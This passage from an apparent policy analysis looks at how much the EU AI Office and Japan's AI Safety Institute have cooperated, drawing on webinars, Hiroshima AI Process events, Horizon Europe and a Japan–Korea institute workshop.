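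J-AISI has also helped Japanese companies understand EU law. On 12 May 2025, the day the Digital Partnership Council met in Tokyo, it supported a University of Tokyo webinar about the AI Office's public consultation on draft guidelines for general-purpose AI models. Tokyo College's *Dealing with the Brussels Effect* (2025) names a Japanese official, academics and company experts as speakers, but nobody from the AI Office.

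The webinar contains the best evidence that information from Japan reached the AI Office and had an effect. Many Japanese companies retrain existing models for their own purposes, and they wanted to know when this would make them "providers" with duties under the AI Act. Fumiko Kudo of the University of Osaka said the new draft clarified this because Japanese experts had asked the EU to do so. Under the draft, a company would generally count as a new provider only if its changes used more than a third of the computing power that defines a general-purpose model. Kudo may be right about the cause, but companies elsewhere had the same problem, and Tokyo College does not say that the request went through J-AISI. Muneki Nemoto of the telecoms company NTT had a more direct route, as a specialist member of the group drafting the EU's code of practice for such models. Neither case required the AI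 Office and J-AISI to cooperate.

The official at the webinar was Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry, a senior participant on the Japanese side. He said the EU had taken an active interest in the Hiroshima AI Process at a G7 discussion the week before. But a year after the pledge to foster interoperability, he still regarded it as an open problem. He worried about how well the AI Act would fit with the process, and he thought much of the Act was excessive.

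J-AISI's list of activities includes two later events that were part of the Hiroshima AI Process: a side event in August 2025 on companies' first reports under the process and their fit with Japan's AI law, and the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI in January 2026. The list gives only titles and dates, so it does not show whether the AI Office attended either event. If it did, its attendance would count as multilateral work.

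The two bodies have also not published a comparison of the EU and Japanese frameworks. The only comparisons in J-AISI's slides of June 2025 are the two with the United States. J-AISI proposes in the slides to use the American framework as a reference point for comparing Japan's guidelines with those of other countries, and a diagram includes the EU among them. A company could work out some of the correspondences itself that way, but a two-step comparison can easily lose details that matter in a binding law.

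If a Japanese company signed the AI Pact, that would show the company chose to sign, but not whether the AI Office and J-AISI had been in contact.

Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that Japan joined in July 2026, gives Japanese researchers access to money for work on societal challenges, according to Times Higher Education's *Horizon Europe* (2026). Universities could also use it for joint projects on AI safety. But the programme covers many kinds of research, and neither the AI Office nor J-AISI brought about Japan's entry.

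### The Japan–Korea workshop

J-AISI's two-day workshop with its South Korean counterpart in October 2026 shows what bilateral work can look like. 春夏冬 describes the programme, drawing on J-AISI's notice of 16 October. On the first day, the Koreans presented their policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese described trials with businesses in fields such as healthcare and robotics. On the second day, J-AISI explained JAI-Trust, its project to build Japanese benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI, and the Koreans presented their work on attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text. The two sides also discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures, a problem they had both worked on in the Network's second exercise.

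J-AISI's notice mentions no signed agreement or plan for a joint project. This suggests that two institutes can hold a technical workshop without first making a formal arrangement, so the lack of a signature on the EU–Japan document does not by itself explain why the AI Office and J-AISI have held no such meeting in public. Korea is closer to Japan, and its institute shares J-AISI's practical interest in testing models in languages other than English, whereas the AI Office has a new law to enforce.

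The AI Office and J-AISI have no bilateral meeting, test or publication on the public record. They may still have exchanged information privately, since their staff have had several chances to talk at Network meetings and neither side would normally announce a call or an email. But J-AISI would probably have publicised a two-day workshop with the EU, as it did within about a week for the one with Korea.
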